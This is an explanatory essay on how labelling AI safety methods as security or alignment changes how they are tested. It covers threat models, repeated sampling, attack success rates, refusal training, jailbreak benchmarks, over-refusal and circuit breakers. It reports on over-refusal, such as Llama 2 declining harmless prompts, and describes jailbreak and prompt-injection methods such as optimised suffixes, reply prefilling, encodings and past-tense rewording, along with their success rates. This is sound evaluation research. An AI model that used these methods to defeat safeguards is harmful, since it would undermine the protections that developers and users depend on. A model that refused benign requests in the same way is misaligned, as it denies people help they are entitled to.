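# How classifying an AI safety method as security or as alignment changes how it is tested

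## Two labels for the same method, and what each asks of a test

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a range of methods to keep their models from causing harm or helping with it. The most common is refusal training, which means fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) to decline requests its developer judges harmful. A tester can check the result by sending the model harmful requests and counting how often it declines. A tester can also try to make the model comply by rewording, disguising or repeating a request, and record how much effort that takes.

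The two scores can differ widely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. With one answer per request, a second language model used as a grader classified none of the answers as harmful. They then collected 100 answers to each request from the same model, keeping the wording unchanged and the randomness of its output at an ordinary default setting. The same grader counted half of the requests as successes for the person asking.

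In the alignment framing, refusal training shapes what a model is disposed to do, whether or not anyone attacks it. People who see it this way will tend to be satisfied with the one-answer test, which tries each request once, in plain form. In the security framing, the same training is a defence against people who deliberately try to defeat it, and the one-answer test leaves out most of what those people do.

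### Safety, security and alignment

The labels have no settled meaning. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

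They explain the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a public rule. Bob recomputes the number and compares the two. If noise has garbled the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But if Eve changes the message on purpose, she can compute a new checksum for it, and Bob won't notice. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only they hold. A checksum could pass any number of tests with random noise and still give no protection against Eve.

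In this scheme, alignment is the part of safety concerned with making a system's goals match what humans intend. Lin and his co-authors list reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers) and Constitutional AI (training on a written set of principles) as alignment methods. They list adversarial training (training a model on attacks) and circuit breakers (which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content) as security methods. They sort the methods by purpose rather than mechanism, since all four change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

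In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that research communities define "safety" and "security" inconsistently. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while some academics count such research as safety and at least one security writer treats safety as a branch of security. In one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about attacks on AI. They worry that academics may ask for "AI safety" rules with attackers in mind, and that officials who read the term narrowly may then write rules that leave attackers out. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas, which may make international agreements harder to draft.

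Two research agendas drew the line between safety and security differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined safety as the prevention of accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. It listed security and deliberate misuse as related problems outside its scope, and discussed adversarial inputs only as one way in which a learned reward function, the score that a system trains to maximise, might go wrong. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made resilience to adversaries part of safety, under the heading of robustness, and gave alignment its own heading. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2021 categories still overlap. The paper's alignment section notes that a system trained to maximise a learned score has an incentive to exploit any error in that score, much as an attacker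 would, so the network that does the scoring needs adversarial robustness too.

More recent papers still define the terms differently. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and Lakera, use safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, accidental or adversarial, and reserve security for protecting a system's assets. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns against equating safety with a system doing what was intended, because what was intended may itself harm others. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that most of what AI companies call safety is closer to security. Singhal starts from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where society's values determine what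 is tolerable. Under their safety policies, developers instead set a boundary for the model and check that it stays inside, and enforcing an owner's boundary is what computer scientists usually mean by security. On that view, refusal training would count as a security measure even if no attacker existed.

The labels are used so loosely that a study's purpose matters more than the word in its title, which reveals very little about what was tested. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that the motive for a study should shape its method. Someone who wants to stop spammers from fooling a particular filter, which the spammers cannot inspect, needs a very different evaluation from someone who wants to know how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail.

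### What a test against attackers has to specify

Carlini and colleagues were writing mostly about image classifiers, which can be fooled by small, carefully chosen changes to a picture, but researchers who test language models have adopted their vocabulary. Its central term is "threat model", which means a statement of who or what might cause the failure, and with what access, knowledge and effort. Without one, a claim that a model is robust can hardly be tested. Either no experiment could contradict it, or a trivial one could, because an attacker with no limits might overwrite the model's weights.

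The two main levels of access are white-box, where an attacker can see the model's weights and internal states, and black-box, where the attacker sees only its outputs. A defence that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. Which level is fair to test against depends on how the model is deployed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that limited access is sometimes the more realistic assumption, and that it may be practical to defend a model that outsiders can only query a limited number of times. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore reasonably rely on a test that would be far too weak for a model anyone can download.

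Either way, Carlini and colleagues insist that the tester assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. They treat the method as public and keep only the key secret. A defender may not rely on hiding the design of the defence, but may keep a small secret that is easy to replace after a leak and that attackers cannot extract by querying the system.

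A static test uses a fixed set of inputs written without regard to the method under test. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs or optimises the attack against that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard static results as necessary but "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned to existing defences. Their standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. A defence can scramble the gradient so that these attacks fail without removing any of the dangerous inputs, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can find those inputs another way.

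Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page that an AI agent reads, can succeed far more often when the attacker can adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that browse the web. Injections replayed exactly as written succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could revise the injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

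### Average case and worst case

Qi and colleagues connect these testing habits to two mathematical objectives. They observe that safety work usually minimises an average. Developers gather a large set of harmful requests and train the model to respond badly to as few of them as possible. If L(x) is the harm that follows from input x, the aim is to reduce the expected value of L(x) when x comes from a fixed distribution of inputs. Security work minimises the largest L(x) within the attacker's reach, because the attacker picks the input. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times has a negligible effect on the average, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

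Random testing is also a poor way to find rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. They recommend adversarial search even where nobody expects an attacker, because a system that a determined adversary cannot break is unlikely to break by chance. Attacks are therefore useful in alignment research too, for finding failures that ordinary inputs would be unlikely to trigger.

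A short calculation links the average to the worst case. Suppose that each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model behaves well 99 times out of 100 (p = 1%), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts (k = 100) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 392 attempts, the chance is 98%. If p is ten times smaller, an attacker can still succeed but needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which is one reason security researchers often report the effort an attack takes as well as its success rate.

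The formula also helps explain the Llama 2 result. If all 50 requests had the same p, failures on half of them within 100 answers would imply a p of about 0.7%. At that rate, a test with one answer to each of the 50 requests would show no failures about 71% of the time. A clean score on the single-answer test therefore gave almost no information about how the model would respond to repeated asking.

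Real attempts are not independent draws with a common p, however, mainly because requests differ. If a model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99, its success rate is 1% after one attempt at each request and still 1% after a thousand. If half of the requests have p = 2% and the rest have p = 0, the average is again 1%, but a hundred attempts at each succeed on 43% of requests, compared with 63% if every request had p = 1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this pattern in data on repeated sampling. Each problem follows the simple law, but the average over problems climbs much more slowly because many problems have very small chances of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same spread in harmful requests to Llama 2. Raising the randomness of the output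 left the average success rate of a single try at around 20% over most settings, but it gave more requests a small chance of success, and success over 49 tries rose.

Attackers can also learn from a refusal and revise the request, which gives them a different, probably higher, p on the next attempt. Using a plain average for p in the formula therefore gives an upper limit for blind repetition, but not for an adaptive attack. For the browser agents' static rates of 0.49% and 4.00%, the limits for unchanged replay over 64 attempts are 27% and 93%. Actual replay would succeed less often, since an injection that fails on a task will often fail there again. The published comparison changes both the wording of the attack and the number of tries, so it does not by itself show how much each contributed.

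Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks one in 200 harmless answers as harmful, then with 100 answers per request it will make that mistake at least once for 39% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this effect, and some of the Llama 2 answers in their repeated test were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% may be somewhat too high.

### Five questions to put to a test

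Any test of a safety method takes a position, stated or not, on five questions. The two framings tend to lead to different answers.

| Question | Security framing | Alignment framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the failure? | A person who sets out to defeat the method | Training that left the model with the wrong dispositions, or a situation it did not prepare the model for |
| Does the test cover the model alone or the whole deployed system? | Often the system, with its filters and monitoring | Usually the model |
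| Which inputs? | Attacks, preferably adaptive ones | Ordinary requests and realistic situations |
| Which number do the testers report? | Attack success rate, or the effort an attacker needs | Share of harmless responses, or how often the model misbehaves of its own accord |
| What counts as a pass? | No attack within the threat model succeeds, or success costs too much | Harm is rare on average, or rarer than before |

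The table shows tendencies, and published work mixes its columns freely, for example on whether to test the model or the whole system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that safety and security both emerge from the interaction of models, tools and data, so testing the model in isolation can miss both. Singhal treats whole-system scope as a mark of safety in particular and sees security as something owners often enforce around one component, which is nearly the opposite of the table.

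The reported attack success rate needs the most care, because papers use the name for different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues show that it is commonly the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, rather than the share of attacks that worked, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow. In one comparison they re-examined, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had the best of 392 answers to each request and the older one had a single answer. When they sampled 50 answers to unaltered requests from Llama 2 at a very high randomness setting, they reached 83%. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) had scored 88%, though with a different grader.

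The choice of grader can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues scored a set of attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers were only translations of the request back into English.

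Measuring attackers' effort avoids some of these problems but creates others. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public prompt injection contest, teams that got past a text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and teams that got past a language model acting as judge needed 506. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the spread between teams was larger than the averages.

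Qi and colleagues describe security evaluation as close to binary, with researchers largely writing off a defence once a single adaptive attack succeeds. They think this is often too harsh, because a method that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm, and they would score it separately with and without an adversary. Singhal sees the difficulty as deciding when to stop. Safety work can stop, at least for a time, when society tolerates the remaining risk. There is no such level against an opponent who keeps adapting, so the system's owner has to decide how much resistance is enough.

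## Refusal training: first a measure of harmlessness, then a defence to be broken

Refusal training starts from a model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. Such a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests, and will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would one for a cake recipe. Developers train it further to refuse harmful requests, usually on written examples first and then on people's judgements of its answers.

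### How developers train a model to refuse

For the supervised stage, people write or select examples that pair a harmful request with a suitable refusal. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If x is the request and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the refusal, the training makes many small changes to the model's weights in order to reduce the loss

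−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})].

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability. With enough varied examples, the model also starts to refuse harmful requests similar to those in the examples.

Written examples show the model one good answer per request, but not which of two imperfect answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human preferences provides that information. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a detailed early account in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They did not include a stage of training on written examples.

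Crowdworkers first held conversations with a model that offered two answers at every turn. To collect data on harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming, and marked the more harmful answer in each pair. This produced about 44,000 comparisons. About 118,000 more came from conversations in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer.

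The researchers then trained a second model, the preference model, to give every answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 500,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward was the score minus a small penalty for drifting from the original model:

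reward = r − λ · D(new model ‖ original model).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ was only 0.001. Nobody instructs the model to refuse at any point in this procedure. It learns to refuse because the preference model gives refusals of harmful requests a high score. (For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers replaced the workers' judgements of harm with those of a model.)

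### Harmlessness as a preference score

To test the training, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their answers at each turn. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings chess players use, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. Models trained on both sets of comparisons were much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone, which workers could red-team far more easily.

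An Elo score only ranks models relative to each other, so a model can beat its predecessor three times out of four and still give harmful help unacceptably often. The score also depends heavily on who is judging. The researchers let workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, and the researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

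The red-teaming used hostile inputs, as a security test would, but the workers' attacks served mainly to produce comparisons, and the headline result was a preference rather than a count of successful attacks. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models, and called the worst case a clear next step. They suspected that their reward was wrong for that purpose and that a heavier penalty for bad answers might have improved the model's worst outputs, but they used the plain score for simplicity and because earlier work had done so.

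Bai and colleagues did worry about too much refusal. Some of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed their data. A flat "I can't answer that" already scores very well on a harmful request and is easy to learn, while helpfulness is hard. And because workers had always marked the more harmful answer, and the conversation then continued from it, the data contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

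### 2023: the same training as a defence

In June 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 guide to testing defences, asked whether a model trained to be harmless stays harmless on the worst input anyone could construct (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Their threat model includes no particular attacker, since they mainly wanted to learn how badly such a model can behave. They mention alignment researchers who fear that an advanced model could do catastrophic harm if it became misaligned even once. Anyone with that worry would need to measure a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, even if nobody were attacking it.

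The team gave itself white-box access but could change only the user's side of a chat. It counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen toxic word or phrase. It tried two existing automated attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model whose developers had fine-tuned it against harmful output. With 30 tokens, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with 84% on GPT-2, an older model without such training.

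The attacks' failure on Vicuna could mean either that the training was a good defence or that the attacks were weak, so Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks. They built puzzles on GPT-2 for which an exhaustive search had already found an input that worked, and ran the attacks on them. The better attack solved 11% of the puzzles, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because it usually missed solutions known to exist, its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. Attacks on models that also accept images gave clearer evidence. Pixels can be changed by tiny amounts, which makes the search much easier, and altered images produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four versions the team attacked. The team conjectured that a better text attack would do the same to text-only models.

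Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, assumed a much more ordinary attacker, a person at a chat window who can't see the weights or change the developer's standing instructions to the model. They collected 32 harmful requests from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their red-teaming. When they sent the requests unaltered, GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 answered none. They then tried some 30 kinds of jailbreak and labelled the answers by hand. The best single jailbreak worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one of the jailbreaks worked on each model.

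Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise with 317 new requests, chosen because both models refused them in plain form. A test with plain requests would therefore have given both models a perfect score. At least one of the three best jailbreaks worked on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Wei and colleagues call this way of counting an "adaptive attack", although it takes the best result from a fixed set of jailbreaks and involves designing nothing new for the model being tested.

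Their explanation of these failures has outlasted the particular jailbreaks. One cause is competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two. The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more from its original training text than from the much smaller set of refusal examples, so it can understand requests in forms those examples never covered, such as an unusual encoding. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve this and may make it worse. GPT-3.5 was safe from one family of encoded requests only because it couldn't read them, whereas GPT-4 could read them and often complied. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea and hypothesises that attacks a model resists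 individually can succeed in combination.

Both causes lie in training, so a reader in the alignment framing could take them as evidence that the model learned its dispositions badly. Wei and colleagues write that safety training can make undesirable behaviour less likely "under normal use", which is a conclusion about alignment, but that existing methods are ineffective against adversaries, which is a conclusion about security.

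Later in July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Carlini co-authored, confirmed the conjecture about text. Its method automates the search for a suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The attacker uses the same kind of loss as supervised refusal training, but where the developer changes the weights to make a refusal likely, the attacker changes only the suffix to make an agreeable opening line likely. After such an opening, the model tends to go on to answer the request.

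The search needs white-box access. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a single suffix worked on 84% of harmful requests that the search had not used. More surprisingly, suffixes that the team found on small open models also worked on commercial models that it could only query. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each model made a reasonable attempt to carry out.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
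|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With one suffix, found on four open models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With several suffixes, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the bottom row, which benefits from extra tries. PaLM 2, Google's model, also had eight chances to answer each time. Even so, the gap between the top and middle rows is large for every model except Claude 2. Claude 2's low figures don't prove it was robust, since the authors got harmful output from it in individual cases by starting with a word game. For GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed with the suffixes, and got nearly all of them through.

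In a footnote, Zou and colleagues say they use "alignment" in the narrow sense then common among people who work on language models, meaning that the model does not generate harmful content. Under that definition, breaking a refusal is the same as breaking alignment. Someone who uses "alignment" to mean that a model's goals match its developers' intentions would need a further argument to show that a broken refusal means broken alignment.

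### Benchmarks for broken refusals

By early 2024 there were many automated attacks and no agreed way to compare them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. The maximum length of the model's answer, a neglected detail, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark fixes that maximum at 512 tokens and supplies 510 harmful "behaviours" for attackers to try to obtain. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 come with a passage of context, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 include an image.

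The contextual requests are meant to avoid questions that a search engine could answer. Plenty of published sources answer general questions about making a drug, but fewer compare several given methods by how easily someone could carry them out unnoticed at home, so a model that does this adds more to the harm.

For a behaviour y, an attack method g that produces N test inputs x₁ to x_N, and a target model f, HarmBench defines the attack success rate as

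ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where the classifier c returns 1 if the model's answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. This is a share of attempts, unlike the share of requests broken at least once that Wei and colleagues reported. The model always picks its most likely next token, so each input has exactly one answer, and the score leaves out the repeated asking that did so much damage to Llama 2 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

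Mazeika and colleagues checked candidate classifiers on difficult cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, and found that many of the classifiers used in earlier work failed. They also set aside 410 of the behaviours as a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) rates the benchmark's own classifier about equal to GPT-4 in agreement with human judgement.

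HarmBench treats refusal training as a security measure. It discusses malicious use and lists refusal training under "model-level defenses", next to input and output filters, which it calls system-level defences. Its stated aim is for models to "never engage in specified harmful behaviors", a worst-case standard. HarmBench tested 33 models and defences against 18 attack methods. No attack worked well on every model, no defence held against every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The paper also introduced R2D2, a model trained on automated attacks, which resisted suffix attacks better than earlier defences.

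Classifiers of this kind need a standard for how good an answer must be to count as harmful. Wei and colleagues had counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, because they wanted to know whether the model would stop refusing. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, instead gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. Many published jailbreaks did far worse on this scale than their inventors had reported. The attacks got models to answer, but the answers were often vague, wrong or useless, a result Souly and colleagues called an "empty jailbreak".

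"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested whether jailbreaks themselves make models less competent. It applied them to an open model that had been trained not to refuse, so that any drop in quality could not come from reluctance. The model's answers got worse, and GPT-4 also did worse on harmless exam questions when they were put in jailbreak form. If a jailbreak gets the model to try to help but the answer is useless, someone worried about misuse can regard it as close to a failed attack, while someone testing whether the model is disposed to go along with harmful requests would still count it as a failure of the model.

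Some attacks still have high success rates when empty answers don't count. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer ten out of ten. It tested 50 harmful requests, with a separate attack designed for each family of models using whatever that family or its interface exposed. The attacks reached 100% on every leading model tried, including several versions of Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also reached 100% on R2D2, where earlier attacks had reached 61%.

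Their results for the smallest Llama 2 chat model show how much it matters to adapt the attack to the model. A prompt template that had worked on all 50 requests with GPT-3.5 worked on none with Llama 2. Adding an automated search that adjusted part of the text to the model raised this to half of the requests, and one more refinement raised it to all of them. The effort was considerable, though, with up to 10,000 search steps and ten restarts allowed per request.

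Two details qualify the scores of 100. The authors read Claude 2.1's answers and found that GPT-4 had wrongly counted about a fifth of them as successful attacks. For several Claude models, they also relied on a feature of Anthropic's interface that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic could have blocked this route by withdrawing the feature, without changing the model, so the result reflects the product as well as the training.

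### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every benchmark described so far. Something similar had already appeared in Wei and colleagues' results, where Claude v1.3 resisted all of their role-play jailbreaks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but also refused a harmless request in the same format.

Researchers therefore test for over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests. The best-known early test is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that look like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, with the standing instructions that Meta originally recommended, flatly refused more than a third of the safe prompts. It seemed to react to alarming words rather than to what the person wanted.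 XSTest belongs on the alignment side because it uses ordinary questions, involves no attacker and tests for poor judgement, although people often use it to check a defence for side effects.

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to sort requests into those they should answer fully and those they should refuse. That works badly when the same question might come from a student or from someone planning harm, because the wording may not reveal which. With GPT-5, released that year, the company introduced "safe completions", a form of training that bases the reward on the content of the answer. The training penalises answers that break OpenAI's content policy, and penalises serious violations more. An answer that stays within the policy earns a higher reward the more helpful it is, whether it gives general information without the dangerous details or declines and suggests an alternative. OpenAI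 reported that GPT-5 was both safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse outright, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

This is close to the hostage negotiator that Bai and colleagues had wanted three years earlier. It also makes counting refusals a poor measure, because a grader that treats every non-refusal as a successful attack would mark a careful, partial and harmless answer as a jailbreak. Developers who instead publish a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives no harmful help, avoid that error but have to decide what counts as help. Unlike a flat refusal, a partial answer may also give a patient attacker something to build on.

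### What counts as a successful attack?

Two position papers from 2025 argue that the whole line of work since 2023 rests on a poorly defined idea of success. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from the way researchers define robustness for image classifiers. For a fixed input x, it is the largest change that an attacker can cause in the model's output:

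δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), taken over all permitted alterations x̃ of x.

The distance d is easy to compute for a classifier, since the label either changes or stays the same. Testers have no such distance for a chatbot, so they ask whether the output is harmful. This is a question about alignment, because the answer depends on what the model should have done. Schwinn and colleagues describe alignment and robustness as "inherently entangled" in such tests. A bad score may mean that an attack moved the model away from its normal behaviour, or that its normal behaviour was never what the benchmark assumed.

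Their example is the copyright portion of HarmBench, which counts reproducing protected text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may reproduce text or code word for word when a user simply asks. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. If such a model reproduced the protected text in all 100 cases and withstood every attack in the other 300, its overall attack success rate would be 25%. A model that never reproduced protected text but failed against a third of the attacks in the other 300 cases, which include weapons and cybercrime, would have the same score.

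Mazeika and colleagues do label each behaviour by category, partly so that developers can test for the harms they care about. Readers can avoid the confusion by looking at each category separately. It also helps to report results for plain requests alongside attacked ones, as Zou and colleagues did. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of their requests before any attack and 46.9% under attack, so only the increase is evidence about robustness. The 8.0% reflects how OpenAI trained the model, or a disagreement about what it should refuse.

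Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, are more concerned with the judges. Whether an output is harmful is subjective, and even people struggle to decide, since few could tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Using language models as judges adds further problems. Citing StrongREJECT, they note that many set-ups count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. Some attacks can fool the judge as well as the model. If a developer filters a model's output with the same judge that the testers use, the system will score perfectly but still let through any harmful output that the judge misses. They also point out that nobody has settled which inputs count as attacks. For example, if a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but doesn't reveal a weakness in the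 model.

Both groups recommend smaller problems. Schwinn and colleagues would test one kind of harm at a time, beginning with harms that a simple program can recognise, such as the use of a slur. They would prefer a task with no moral content. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden input, and researchers could then compete to extract the key. Everyone would know in advance that a successful input exists, as in the puzzles that Carlini and colleagues set for GPT-2, and nobody would need a judge. Schwinn and colleagues also want shared leaderboards and more work on open models. When a company updates a closed model and a published attack stops working, as happened after Zou and colleagues' paper, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter.

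Rando and colleagues think every paper should state its purpose. They accept a loose definition of harm in papers meant to expose a real vulnerability, provided that the danger is clear and immediate. For papers meant to advance the science, they think researchers should work on formal problems where they can measure progress.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guard a secret key perfectly and still help someone build a weapon. Researchers who concentrated on well-defined problems with image classifiers produced defences that withstood tiny changes to pixels but failed on simple changes of colour. People found by hand that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to defeat most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Real attackers also face filters and account monitoring. The key-guarding test would isolate robustness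 very well, but it would leave out the question Bai and colleagues began with, which was whether people find the model's behaviour harmful.

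## Circuit breakers: one paper that claims both alignment and robustness

Refusal training changes how a model replies to harmful requests, but attackers keep finding ways to get harmful replies anyway. In June 2024, researchers at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety proposed training the model's internal processing instead, so that it breaks down when the model starts to write something harmful. Their paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), has both labels in its title. Several of the researchers had also worked on the suffix attack of 2023 or on HarmBench.

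### How representation rerouting works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, which researchers call a representation. In Llama-3-8B, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024, each list has 4,096 numbers. A representation is a vector, so it has a length and a direction, and earlier studies had linked particular directions to ideas such as refusal.

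Zou and colleagues fine-tune the model on two datasets. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which they generated with a model that had no safety training. They dropped examples that closely resembled HarmBench's standard requests to keep the benchmark a fair test. The "retain set" contains text that the model should keep processing as before, mainly ordinary conversations and prompts from the over-refusal test XSTest.

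Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the team added refusals to the retain set to keep the training from erasing them. They also included harmful answers in the circuit breaker set without the requests that had led to them. The training relies on the internal states that occur when a model gives a harmful answer, and a model that refuses well seldom gives one.

Training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. Write r_old(x) and r_new(x) for the two models' representations of the same text x. For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

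L_s = ReLU(cos(r_old(x), r_new(x))),

where the cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training therefore turns the new representation away from the old one until the two are at right angles, and gains nothing by turning it further. For text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

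L_r = ‖r_old(x) − r_new(x)‖.

At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r.

For Llama 3, α was 10. The weight on rerouting starts near 10 and the weight on retaining starts near 0, and both reach 5 on the last step. The early steps therefore mostly disrupt harmful processing, while the later ones give more weight to preserving everything else. Training took only 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

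Neither loss term specifies what the model should say instead of the harmful answer. Under attack, the model often starts to comply and then produces meaningless text. Zou and colleagues suggest rerouting towards a direction associated with refusal, but left that for later work.

### Removing a hazard

The paper uses three terms from safety engineering: hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The owner of a chemical plant could replace a toxic chemical with a harmless one (removing the hazard), repair a faulty valve (fixing a vulnerability) or keep people away from the building (reducing exposure). Zou and colleagues define a language model's hazard as its ability to produce harmful output. Adversarial training fixes vulnerabilities to particular attacks, and input filters reduce exposure to attacks. Zou and colleagues claim that circuit breakers remove the hazard.

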